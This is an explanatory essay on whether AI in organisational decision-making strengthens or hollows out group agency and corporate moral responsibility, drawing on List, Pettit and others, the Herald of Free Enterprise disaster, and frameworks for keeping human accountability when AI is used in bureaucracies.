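# Whether AI in organisational decision-making strengthens or hollows out group agency

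## Organisations as agents and the parts of a decision that AI can take over

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, to hold goals and beliefs of its own and to act on them. Philosophers call a collective with this capacity a group agent, and many of them think that some group agents have moral duties and deserve blame for failing them, because such organisations can respond to reasons, deliberate and correct themselves. Organisations now hand parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI) software, which checks claims, scores borrowers, drafts letters and sometimes carries out a whole chain of tasks. People disagree about whether this strengthens or hollows out the organisations' agency, and the answer depends a good deal on which parts of a decision AI takes over.

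### What makes an organisation an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) sets three conditions that any agent must meet. It must have representational states that encode how things are (its "beliefs"), motivational states that encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals"), and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so in principle an animal, a robot or a firm can meet them.

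A bank meets these conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and risk reports represent the state of its loans, its board has adopted a target for losses, and when the reports show defaults rising above the target, the bank lends less. All of this can continue after any particular employee leaves. The pedestrians on a street each have beliefs and desires, but the crowd has none of its own to act on. List's standard for group agency is quite demanding. Workers on strike act together and may share an intention, yet he attributes the agency to the individual workers. Quarrels inside an organisation, however, do not disqualify it as an agent.

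It is tempting to treat all this as a figure of speech, with "the bank wants" as shorthand for what its managers want. List's answer is an argument from explanatory indispensability, and it has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that the entity really has that property.

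We are therefore provisionally justified in taking these collectives to be agents. List supports the first premise with examples from social science practice, where economists model firms as rational actors and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. The second premise applies to firms the same reasoning that leads people to accept that electromagnetic fields exist. The first premise is easier to challenge because it is partly an empirical claim. If someone could explain a particular firm just as well by what its staff do, the argument would no longer hold for that firm.

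For List, being interpretable as an agent is only evidence that an entity meets the three conditions, whereas some philosophers hold that it is all there is to being an agent. On List's view, an organisation's output could therefore still look purposeful from outside after AI has greatly changed the inner workings that produce it.

Peter French described those inner workings in 1979. As Fourie (2026) summarises the idea in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and a set of decision-making rules, which turns the intentions and acts of individual people into a corporate decision. If one loan officer thinks a bakery is a bad risk, that is only the officer's opinion. The bank refuses the loan when its credit committee votes against it under the lending policy and the right person signs,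 even if the officer who first handled the file would have granted it.

Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie considers the strongest, denies that the result is a real agent. He argues that actions always originate in members. On his view, a corporation carries out their intentions and to some degree shapes them, but it has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because it has no conscious mind to hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) sets out French's linguistic reply that some predicates, such as "passed an amendment" or "disbanded", can be true only of collectives. That seems insufficient, since a legislature can pass an amendment without having a mind. List's argument does more to meet the objection. Someone who sides with Velasquez can still ask whether the people in a company, taken together, notice and correct what the company does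 wrong, and most of what follows about AI still holds when put in those terms.

### One decision in six steps

Organisations usually make decisions in several steps. Suppose a man who has lost his job applies to a public agency for help with his rent. Somebody has to gather the facts, frame the options, weigh them, decide, give reasons and later review the result. The agency can delegate any of these deliberative steps to an AI system, which can either advise a person or produce output that takes effect automatically.

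| Step | The system advises | The system decides automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | It finds the man's wage records and marks a missing month for the caseworker to check. | It copies an income figure from a tax database into the file, and nobody confirms it. |
| Framing options | It suggests paying, refusing or asking for more evidence. The caseworker can add an emergency payment. | It routes every file to "pay" or "refuse", and no third route exists. |
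| Weighing | It shows a risk score beside the caseworker's notes from the interview. | Its score alone settles how much the missing month counts against him. |
| Deciding | It recommends refusal, and the caseworker signs or does not. | It refuses the claim, and no payment goes out. |
| Giving reasons | It drafts a letter, which the caseworker corrects. | It sends the letter. |
| Reviewing | It lists refusals that look out of line, and a supervisor reopens some of them. | It closes the man's complaint, or resets its own cut-off in the light of past results. |

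The two columns differ in whether a person has to do something before the output takes effect. This test applies to each step, which is easy to forget when an agency assures the public that "a human makes the final decision". If software has already entered the wrong income and removed the emergency payment from the menu, the caseworker who signs the refusal has made only a small part of the decision. Advice can also gradually become a decision when the people who receive it stop checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it.

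Many organisations let the system handle routine cases and pass the hard ones to staff. British regulators counted such arrangements in a 2024 survey of financial firms. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 55% of the firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions alone but people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The semi-autonomous arrangement is often cautious, but that depends on who picks out the ambiguous cases. If the system does, then classing a case as routine is itself an automated decision, and a case that is unusual in a way the designers didn't foresee may never reach a person.

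### Three kinds of system

"AI" covers at least three kinds of software here, and they fail differently.

The oldest kind of system applies fixed rules. Legislators or managers write a rule (pay if income is below one figure and savings are below another), and programmers turn it into code. Strictly, this is automation, and many people would not call it AI, but organisations have used it for the same purpose. The same facts always give the same answer, and a critic with access to the code can find the line that produced it. If the rule is bad or the programmers mistranslated it, the software will repeat the mistake in every case where the mistake applies.

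Machine-learned prediction works from past cases. Developers take thousands of old claims whose outcomes they know and fit a statistical model to them. The model then gives each new claim a number, say a 20% probability that it contains an error. Nobody wrote down how much a missing payslip should count; the fitting procedure set that. People still choose what the model is to predict and what happens at which score, and the second choice is less technical than it looks. Let *p* be the probability of an error, *L* the loss that an inquiry would prevent and *c* the cost of the inquiry. An agency that counts only its own money will investigate when

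*pL* > *c*.

If *L* is £1,000 and *c* is £100, it investigates every claim with a probability above 10%, our man's included. But an inquiry delays the rent money of honest claimants too. Put the harm of that delay at *h* for each of them, and the rule becomes

*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

If *h* is £400, the cut-off rises to about 36% and he gets his money. A better model estimates *p* more accurately, so the agency makes fewer mistakes under either rule. But the agency can't use a better estimate of *p* to decide whether *h* belongs in the formula.

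Learning systems are also harder to predict than written rules. Andreas Matthias, whom List quotes, argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine is in principle unable to predict its future behaviour and so cannot be responsible for it. List accepts much of the claim about unpredictability, but he thinks unpredictability alone does not free manufacturers and operators from responsibility.

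The newest kind is the language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text; an agent connects such a model to tools so that it can open files, send messages or change records. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own. Agents differ from the other two kinds mostly in how much of a decision they can handle. A rule engine or a risk score fits into one or two rows of the table, whereas an agent can read the man's file, propose what to do about it, write to him for the missing payslip, and compose a fluent explanation of the refusal, which may or may not match what produced it. A single claim can easily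 pass through all three kinds of system in an afternoon.

### How much organisations have delegated

Use of AI is now close to universal among the organisations that consultants survey. Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. AI agents are less common. In organisations with revenues of at least a billion dollars, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier; in smaller ones the figure was unchanged at 22%. Agents are used most in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which are far removed from decisions about people's rent. Half of the respondents said AI helped them make better decisions, but only 37% said it had any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Even if members do make better decisions, their organisation does not necessarily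 perform better.

Those numbers measure the use of AI. IBM (2026) asked chief executives about decisions that take effect without a person, and they estimated that AI already makes 25% of operational decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified" and expected 48% by 2030. Business Today (2026) dropped that important qualification and reported the figure as a share of operational decisions in general. The magazine's examples show that the executives had in mind decisions such as updating prices, allocating stock, rerouting shipments and automatically repairing technical faults. Because these are executives' guesses and IBM sells AI, the 25% is best read as a rough indication. In the same survey, 64% of the executives said they were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI-generated input, where AI advises on much larger matters but does not decide them.

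Finance offers a closer look. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, gives the headline figure; the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put use at 75%. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays the Financial Times, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they reported on themselves. (The 2% is a share of firms, whereas the one in fifty from 2024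 was a share of uses, so the match between them says nothing about a trend.)

So in late 2026, at least in this industry, AI mostly gives advice, and firms acknowledge few decisions that it makes automatically. But the survey also found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important, and that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use. A trader who makes the final decision on a trade may therefore be relying on advice that nobody in the bank can fully explain.

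### Better at reaching goals, worse at judging them

List's three conditions do not require an agent to be able to revise its goals. An organisation with excellent data, quick execution and a target that nobody ever reconsiders meets all three. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human. On this thin understanding of agency, AI strengthens an organisation's agency if it helps the organisation represent the world more accurately and act faster.

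Bearing duties requires more, and List treats moral agency as the more demanding status. The relevant capacities are to recognise reasons and act on them, to deliberate collectively, and to review one's own conduct and change course. "Hollowing out" here means losing these capacities while output holds steady or grows. Suppose the rent agency cuts wrongful payments by a third and answers claims in a day instead of a month, but lets go the caseworkers who used to notice that people just out of hospital tend to lack payslips, and no one left has the job of asking about *h*. The agency now reaches its goal more effectively but is less able to judge whether the goal, as written into the software, is the right one. AI might also strengthen these capacities, for example if a system that lists anomalous refusals showed a supervisor the hospital pattern years before any caseworker pieced it together.

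Philosophers have begun to ask whether AI systems could be members of group agents, and how their presence might affect a group's obligations. This was one of the two themes of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop held at Oxford by the Institute for Ethics in AI. Here, "mixed group agent" means an organisation in which AI systems fill roles that human members used to fill.

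In 1985 Patricia Werhane imagined the extreme case, Robotron, a company run entirely by robots and computers. Robotron has everything French's decision structure requires and behaves as an intentional system, but Werhane denied that it was a moral agent. Ouyang and Shiner replied in *Organizations and Agency* (1995) that the example does not count against French, because he used intention only to define a thin kind of agency, in which something is an agent's act if the agent did it intentionally under some true description. They may well be right about French, but their reply does not settle whether Robotron, with its complete decision structure, is a moral agent, or identify what it would have to add to become one.

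## What makes an organisation fit to bear duties

A wolf has beliefs and goals and acts on them, yet nobody blames it for killing a sheep. If Werhane is right, Robotron is in much the same position as the wolf, and the puzzle is what ordinary companies have that it lacks, supposing they have anything of the kind. Philip Pettit, a philosopher who developed the theory of group agency together with List, gave an influential answer in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007). An agent is "fit to be held responsible" for a choice, in his phrase, if it meets three conditions:

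1. *Value relevance:* the agent faces a choice in which it can do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. *Value judgment:* it has the understanding, and access to the evidence, that it needs to judge the options by those standards.
3. *Value sensitivity:* it has enough control to choose as its judgment requires, and to do so because the judgment requires it.

A wolf cannot make value judgments. A person acting under a compulsion may judge well but still lack value sensitivity. A company choosing between brands of printer paper usually faces no value-relevant choice.

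Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, later compared these conditions to the traditional catechism's grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. He also distinguishes being exempt from having an excuse. An agent that lacks the general capacity to meet the conditions, such as a small child, is exempt from blame. An agent that has this capacity may still have an excuse in a particular case, because it could not have known what was at stake or because someone threatened it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses similar conditions (moral agency, relevant information and free choice) and thinks companies meet the information condition fairly easily, since a company is no worse placed than a person to find out what harm its actions do.

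### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Pettit's main example is the loss of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the number of deaths as 193.

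The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the ferry's doors, was asleep. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain, and the captain did not check. But he was following the same system as every earlier captain of the ship, and the company's senior captain had approved it, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by the marine insurer UK P&I Club. The company's standing orders did not mention the doors. Its ferries had already left port with doors open at least five times, and managers who knew of some of these incidents had not told the other captains.

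*The MV Herald of Free Enterprise Capsized 30 Years Ago*, a post on a maritime forum, quotes one of the company's captains, who warned management in writing that nothing on the bridge showed whether the doors were shut. Between June 1985 and October 1986, three captains asked for an indicator light. One manager replied that the company already paid somebody to close the doors. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights on its other ships.

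Justice Barry Sheen, who led the official inquiry, said the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun shared the blame. *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that he also found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company's management. A manslaughter prosecution of the company still failed in 1990, largely because English law required prosecutors to show that one sufficiently senior person was guilty.

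The company seems to meet Pettit's three conditions. Running a ferry with no check on its doors puts lives at risk, so the choice was value-relevant. The captains' letters gave the company what it needed to judge the practice unsafe, and it could have acted on that judgment by installing a light. The blame individuals deserve, even added up, looks too small for what happened, and Pettit assigns the rest to the company.

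### Causing harm, paying for it and deserving blame

Responsibility in Pettit's sense is the kind that makes blame appropriate. It differs from causal responsibility, which is all people mean when they say that a hurricane was responsible for a ruined roof. The open doors were responsible for the deaths in this causal sense. Pettit's sense also differs from accountability. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it has to answer for it or pay for it, whether or not it did anything wrong, as when the law makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake.

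Accountability is much easier to arrange than responsibility. Parliament could make the rent agency accountable for its refusals, without making it fit for blame, by requiring it to compensate every tenant whom its software wrongly refuses. The tenants would get their money even if nobody at the agency could still tell a wrongful refusal from a rightful one.

Blaming also differs from training. An owner can scold a dog into better habits without the dog understanding why. Pettit points out that the same technique tends to backfire on a person who sees through it, whereas blame can be entirely open because it appeals to reasons the person can recognise. A fine can work on a company as either training or blame. The finance department may simply add it to the cost of doing business, or the board may take it as a reason to find out what went wrong.

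### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza analysed the capacity behind value judgment and value sensitivity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask what the process that actually produced an action, which they call the mechanism, would have produced if the reasons had been different. For an agent to be responsible, its mechanism must be moderately reasons-responsive, which requires regular receptivity and at least weak reactivity.

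Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. It is regular if the reasons an agent would recognise include moral reasons and form an intelligible pattern that is grounded in reality. Suppose a toymaker would see a reason to recall a toy that had injured twenty children but no reason to recall one that had injured thirty. It is right about the first toy, but its judgments together form no intelligible pattern, so it is not regularly receptive.

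Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of it than of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. The same mechanism need only lead the agent to act differently in one possible situation because it has sufficient reason to. A toymaker that always recognises when it ought to recall a toy, but hardly ever does so, meets this standard. They justify the low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so an agent that can act on one reason can act on others.

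The philosopher Alfred Mele offers a good counterexample, a man whose fear of open spaces is so severe that he would not go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. The fact that he would leave in a fire does not show that he could have gone to the wedding. Some organisations are similar. A company may withdraw a product as soon as its lawyers object but have no way for a nurse's complaint to have the same effect, because its complaints desk, unlike its legal department, cannot stop a sale. Weak reactivity therefore seems too low a standard for organisations. It is more informative to ask which kinds of reason an organisation can act on, and how reliably.

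Kendy Hess applied this approach to companies in *The Free Will of Corporations (and Other Collectives)* (2014), responding to the objection that a company never acts freely because outside forces move it like a puppet. Hess argues that a suitably organised company has its own sources of action and its own reasons-responsive mechanism. It has commitments about what is true and what is worth doing, which can persist in its policies and work habits as managers change. When it acts on these commitments, it acts freely in the sense that responsibility requires. It can do so under pressure from shareholders and markets, just as people can act freely under pressure from family and money.

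By this standard the ferry company was probably responsible. Its managers could read and understand the captains' letters, and the lights it fitted afterwards suggest that the same structure could act when given sufficient reason. A defender of the company might reply that public outrage had by then created a different mechanism. This is hard to refute, because Fischer and Ravizza offer no precise way to tell when one mechanism ends and another begins, and organisations often restructure themselves. The same problem arises when organisations adopt AI. An agency that replaces interviews with a risk score has, on any natural way of counting, changed its mechanism, so its good record with interviews is weak evidence that it will respond to the same reasons in future.

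### A voice of its own

Hess's answer to the puppet objection depends on the organisation having its own judgments, rather than those of whoever runs it. Pettit (2023) explains in *Five elements of group agency* how a group of people can come to have such judgments.

The members of a group first need what Pettit calls purposive flexibility, an organisation that lets them pursue their goals across a range of circumstances. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft. A coastguard's procedures do determine this. The members must also acquiesce, which means knowingly playing their parts and accepting that others play theirs. Acquiescence must be intentional but need not be voluntary. A worker who takes a factory job because the alternative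 is starvation still acquiesces. Ants do not, because their contributions to the colony are more or less mechanical.

The members also need something to acquiesce in, and here Pettit borrows from Thomas Hobbes. In the simplest case, they authorise one spokesperson to declare what the group believes and intends, and then act accordingly. Because the members have agreed to act on the spokesperson's words, those words determine the group's attitudes, rather than reporting them as a pollster reports public opinion. When authorised officers sign a loan agreement for a company, unhappy shareholders cannot later claim that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended.

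A group that follows a single dictator in this way has a mind, but one borrowed from the dictator. Hobbes thought that a group could follow the majority of its members instead. Pettit objects that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, so the members have to check each result against their earlier decisions and choose what to give up when they conflict. They may end up adopting a view that most of them voted against. Pettit calls the result a constructed voice, and it is his main reason for saying that such a group makes up its own mind.

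The last of the five elements is the ability to make commitments, which a group with a voice has. Suppose the rent agency tells a landlord that it intends to pay by Friday, and then does not pay. An outsider who had predicted the payment could say that he had misread the agency. The agency cannot say this about itself, because its own statement established the intention. Pettit calls such a statement an avowal. The agency's only remaining excuse is that it changed its mind, and a pledge would have ruled out that excuse too. An organisation can pledge its intentions but not its beliefs, since new evidence may oblige it to change them. Many commitments are silent. Everyone expects companies to respect property and tell the truth, and a company that does nothing to cancel the expectation counts as having accepted it.

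For Pettit, holding an agent responsible largely means holding it to its word, spoken or unspoken. An organisation that uses a language model to write its letters may make far more promises than before, but it can still keep them only if its members know what it has promised and arrange their work to match.

### Three tests

These theories differ in detail, but together they support three tests of whether an organisation is fit to bear duties. The tests apply whether people or software do most of the organisation's work.

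1. Does the organisation notice moral reasons and act on them? This combines value judgment with value sensitivity, or receptivity with reactivity.
2. Does it form judgments that are its own? They are its own if they come out of procedures in which it weighs and revises its views, and if its members are prepared to act on the result.
3. Can it correct itself? It must be able to discover that its conduct, or a rule behind that conduct, was wrong, and then change it.

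The case for the third test comes from Pettit's discussion of a company that tries to excuse itself by announcing that it cannot make moral judgments about, say, selling toxic food. Pettit replies that the announcement is self-defeating, because the company must understand right and wrong to make it. This reply seems inadequate, because the announcement shows only that whoever wrote it understands right and wrong. The people who approve the food may never apply those concepts.

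Pettit has a better reply to a more modest plea. A company might grant that it can tell right from wrong but say that it cannot make its staff comply. Pettit answers that most companies have the resources to set up whatever monitoring they need, and that a company cannot for long excuse itself by citing the lack of a capacity it could give itself. It might reasonably ask for time after the first or second failure, but not after later ones. An organisation that can correct itself is therefore answerable for its other weaknesses as well.

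An organisation can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, as the rent agency illustrates:

| Test | A low degree | A higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasons | Staff take hardship into account only after a newspaper has reported it. | Any caseworker who learns of hardship can halt a refusal, and caseworkers usually do. |
| Its own judgments | The agency adopts a supplier's cut-off score and does not ask what it assumes. | Managers argue about how much harm a delay does to honest claimants, settle on a figure for *h*, and can defend it. |
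| Self-correction | It reopens a refusal when the tenant goes to court. | It looks for the pattern behind successful complaints and rewrites the rule. |

There is no sharp line between organisations that have these capacities and those that lack them, just as there is no exact age at which children become old enough to deserve blame. An organisation may also do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a small charity with a strong conscience but chaotic records will notice many moral reasons but learn little from its mistakes.

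### More power, same conscience

An organisation's power may grow faster than any of these capacities. Suppose the agency decides 1,000 claims a month, 50 of which involve a hardship that the rules don't mention. Caseworkers notice 40 of the 50, and the agency wrongly refuses the other ten. It then installs software that lets it decide 10,000 claims a month. Now 500 involve such a hardship, and the agency notices 300 and wrongly refuses the other 200. It has become more powerful, because it settles the rent of ten times as many households and could get any of those decisions morally wrong. It also reaches its goals better, but it is a worse duty-bearer because the share of hardship cases it notices has dropped from 80% to 60%.

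Even if the share had stayed at 80%, the agency would now wrongly refuse 100 people a month. To judge the software fairly, we would have to know what used to happen to the other 9,000 claimants. If they were waiting in a queue with their rent unpaid, the agency was failing them too, and deciding their claims is a moral gain. But the agency's duty to notice hardship has grown with its caseload, so the same caseworkers with the same habits are no longer enough.

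In line with this, List suggests that the law could require powerful group agents in high-stakes settings to show, before they receive a charter or licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company could not have shown this, it should not have been running ferries. The requirement would not apply to a village chess club.

### The case against corporate responsibility

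Many people reject the idea that companies can be moral agents. Some legal scholars and economists describe a company as a nexus of contracts, a web of agreements among investors, managers and staff. A market is also a web of contracts, and it "thinks" bank shares are overpriced only in a figurative sense, so the same is said to be true of companies. Pettit replies that this argument is invalid. Trees consist of cells and are not agents, but it does not follow that animals, which also consist of cells, are not agents. Companies have a decision structure, which markets lack. The reply defeats the analogy, but it does not by itself establish that a company is a *moral* agent.

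Velasquez raises a deeper objection, that a company's actions originate in its members. In a 1983 article he argued that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if that agent both formed the intention and carried it out with its own body, which a company cannot do. David Rönnegard (2013) argues that companies' lack of autonomy alone rules them out as moral agents. List responds by comparing a company with a human body. A person's muscles and cerebellum (a part of the brain) contribute to everything the person does, yet the person is the agent, and would still be the agent if a device that was itself an agent took over the cerebellum's work. The comparison is imperfect, since a clerk, unlike a muscle, can refuse an order. But List's argument requires only that the clerk could be to blame for one thing and the company for another. Pettit divides responsibility in this way, holding the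 company responsible for procedures that made a failure likely and the employee responsible for going along with them.

Another dispute concerns List's premise that we cannot make sense of some organisations without treating them as agents. List and Pettit defend it, as Lars Moen summarises them, by arguing that a group has considerable control over how it forms its judgments. Moen rejects the premise in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), arguing that members vote strategically to get control of their groups and that we miss this if we treat the group as the agent. He is surely right about some committees. If a faction has captured a board, the board's "own judgment" is the faction's, and the organisation does badly on the second test. That is a reason to examine each organisation separately, but it does not show that no organisation passes.

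Others hold that a moral agent must be capable of guilt. Björnsson and Hess (2017) reply that a company can have states that play the same role as guilt, for instance by leading it to admit a wrong and make amends. Whether readers accept this reply depends on whether they think guilt matters for its effects or for how it feels, and facts about companies can't settle that question.

List warns that a collective is not necessarily responsible for harm that individual blame fails to cover, even though the opposite inference would help his own side. Such shortfalls sometimes occur, and he finds them regrettable. He imagines a freak crush in a town centre in which people are hurt but nobody is to blame, because the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved properly. An individualist can say that nobody else is to blame for the ferry disaster either, at least once everyone on board and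 ashore has received their proper share of blame. Showing that the ferry company differed from the crowd requires showing that it met the conditions for responsibility, and the captains' letters are much better evidence of this than the number of dead.

*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, a direct reply to Pettit, accepts for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility but denies that we should attribute it to them. It argues that doing so achieves nothing desirable that we could not achieve otherwise, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. An ordinary corporate fine illustrates the worry about liberal values, because the cost may fall on a cleaner who loses her job or a pensioner who holds shares, neither of whom did anything wrong.

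Pettit argues for holding companies responsible because individuals often have good excuses. They did not know what their work would lead to, they followed established practice, or they were afraid of losing their jobs. If we accept these excuses, as we often should, and blame nobody else, then people can band together to do profitable harm with relative impunity. Pettit adds that blaming an organisation can help it acquire the capacities that blame presupposes. The sceptic can answer that lawmakers could close the loophole with inspections, licences and compulsory compensation, none of which requires moral blame. This may well be correct for deterrence, but it is less convincing for the kind of blame that demands an explanation, because a company can pay compensation year after year without anyone in it asking whether the practice was wrong. The point about innocent members counts mainly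 against certain punishments, since a public rebuke or an order to change a procedure does the cleaner very little harm.

### If only people have duties

If the sceptics are right that a company never has duties of its own, individuals may still answer for what it does. List identifies three kinds of role in which they may do so: carrying out a group's decisions, as managers and officials do; authorising those decisions, as directors and shareholders do; or designing the organisation. People are responsible to the extent that they play these roles knowingly and voluntarily.

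Blame for a group's decision is hard to divide among its members. If a board of nine votes seven to two for a dangerous policy, the policy would still have passed had any one of the seven voted against it. A rule that holds people responsible only for the difference they made would therefore excuse them all. List mentions a better criterion, under which a contribution counts if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any five votes are enough to pass a policy on this board, and each supporter's vote is a necessary part of some such five, so all seven count as contributors.

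The three tests then become questions about whether people in an organisation can do their duty through it. The ferry captains reported a danger, which was about all they could do, but the managers who could have acted did not. On the sceptics' view, those managers wronged the passengers, and so did whoever designed a system in which a manager could dismiss a captain's warning with a note. An AI system can also weaken or strengthen people's ability to do their duty. A caseworker who sees only a score cannot know that a claimant has just left hospital, so she has an excuse, and the question becomes whether the managers who removed the interview did wrong. If the software instead shows her the hospital record, she loses the excuse and can do her job better. Hollowing out would still matter on this view, because people would lose the means to find out what they ought to do and act on it together.

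Suppose the rent agency discovers that it wrongly refused several hundred people twenty years ago, and that everyone who ran it then has retired or died. Pettit and List can say that the agency itself did wrong and owes those people an apology. A sceptic can say that the present staff have good reason to compensate them, perhaps even a duty to, but on the sceptic's view nobody who wronged them is still at the agency.

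## Whether an AI system is a member, a tool or part of the structure

An organisation can outlast everyone in it. If a company's directors retire one after another and new people replace them, the company still owes the debts and, on Pettit's view, the apologies it owed before. It is less clear what survives when AI systems replace the directors.

Suppose a toymaker has a board of ten directors who decide which toys to sell and which to recall, and any motion needs six votes. Each year one director retires and a language-model agent takes the seat, reads the board papers, argues in meetings and votes. (Company law in many countries would forbid this, so suppose the law has changed.) After ten years all the directors are AI agents, although the designers, packers and complaints clerks are still people. The company still sells toys and pays its bills. If the company was fit to bear duties at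 the start, and if an all-machine firm like Werhane's Robotron would not be fit to bear them, then the company may have lost something. What it lost, if anything, and when, depends on whether the agents are members of the group, tools or part of its structure.

### Why agents make awkward tools

The simplest answer is that the AI systems are tools and the board has shrunk. After five retirements, the toymaker has five directors and five software tools. Whoever uses a tool is responsible, even if the tool influences what they do, so the remaining directors answer for how they use the software, and the company keeps its duties. On this view, nothing is lost until the tenth year, when no director is left to use the software, and even then one can blame the shareholders who installed it.

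Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* why general-purpose agents are hard to classify as tools. They take from Martin Heidegger the idea that a tool has a definite purpose and gets its meaning from a person who applies it to a problem. A program that forecasts doll sales fits that description. The description is a poor fit for an agent that forecasts sales, reads injury reports, drafts replies to parents and orders services from other software with no person in between. Users of such an agent also cannot see how it works, and its behaviour depends on developers, data suppliers and overseers in several organisations. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* likewise describes these systems as neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents.

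In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses much the same explanatory test for AI systems as he does for firms. A system counts as an agent that makes choices only if treating it as one explains its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does. A thermostat fails this test because describing its switch explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Similarly, a program that votes for a recall whenever reported injuries pass ten is a tool, even if it formally has a seat. A system counts as an agent if its votes make sense only in light of what it takes the evidence to show and what it is trying to achieve.

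List thinks such a system could even have free will, which for him requires intentional agency, alternative courses of action and control over what one does, but not consciousness. Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, so he finds it plausible that great apes have free will, although they largely lack the capacity to bear responsibility. An AI director could therefore stop being a tool long before it could bear moral responsibility.

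### Muscles, sinews and ligaments

Schmitz and Bryson want to keep responsibility with people, and they treat AI as more than a tool but not as a moral agent. A public agency can rely on its officials partly because they have a lasting aversion to losing their jobs, status or liberty. Engineers can make software respond to penalties too, but an operator or an intruder can just as easily switch off that response or erase the memory it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson do not consider deleting a misbehaving system a way of holding it responsible.

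This is a good argument against putting AI systems in an official's place within a scheme of rewards and penalties, but a weaker argument that they cannot respond to moral reasons. Pettit would describe a penalty that works only through aversion as training. And an official on her last day before retirement has little to gain or lose, but she can still see that a refusal would be cruel.

They propose that AI should have the status that hierarchy, written procedure and record-keeping already have in a bureaucracy. None is a moral agent, but all affect what officials can do and who answers for it. AI systems can be the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" that connect an organisation's direction, which people set, with its actions. An official may cite an AI system's output much as she would cite a rule or a precedent, and she remains as responsible as before.

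The danger they want to avoid is an *ethics sink*. This is a responsibility gap (a harm for which nobody is fully to blame) that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. Suppose a toy injures several children and the toymaker announces that the AI system in seat six misjudged the risk and that the company has removed it. The parents' anger now has a target, and nobody asks who gave the system a vote. Schmitz and Bryson name two likely causes of such mistakes: people take a shutdown for a punishment, or they infer a moral agent from a human-like voice and manner. They regard ethics sinks as the result of design decisions, and offer a framework of three rules for avoiding them:

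1. Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI systems make or affect. The people who answer for a decision need real discretion over it as well as something to lose. Without that discretion they become what Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they could not steer.
2. Make sure that people can verify the system's output. They need not understand the model to do so. If it lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the list against the documents.
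3. Introduce AI only where it does not inhibit either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy here means carrying out the law faithfully. Stewardship means keeping conditions stable over the long term for the public and the government.

The third rule is hard to satisfy because an agency can become quicker and more exact at carrying out the law while losing the people who would have resisted a bad order. Schmitz and Bryson follow the political theorist Bernardo Zacka in attributing stewardship to the varied moral outlooks of officials, who correct one another and sometimes question instructions or blow the whistle. They think that most agencies can still improve on one purpose without damaging the other, because ordinary inefficiency keeps them well below their best on both.

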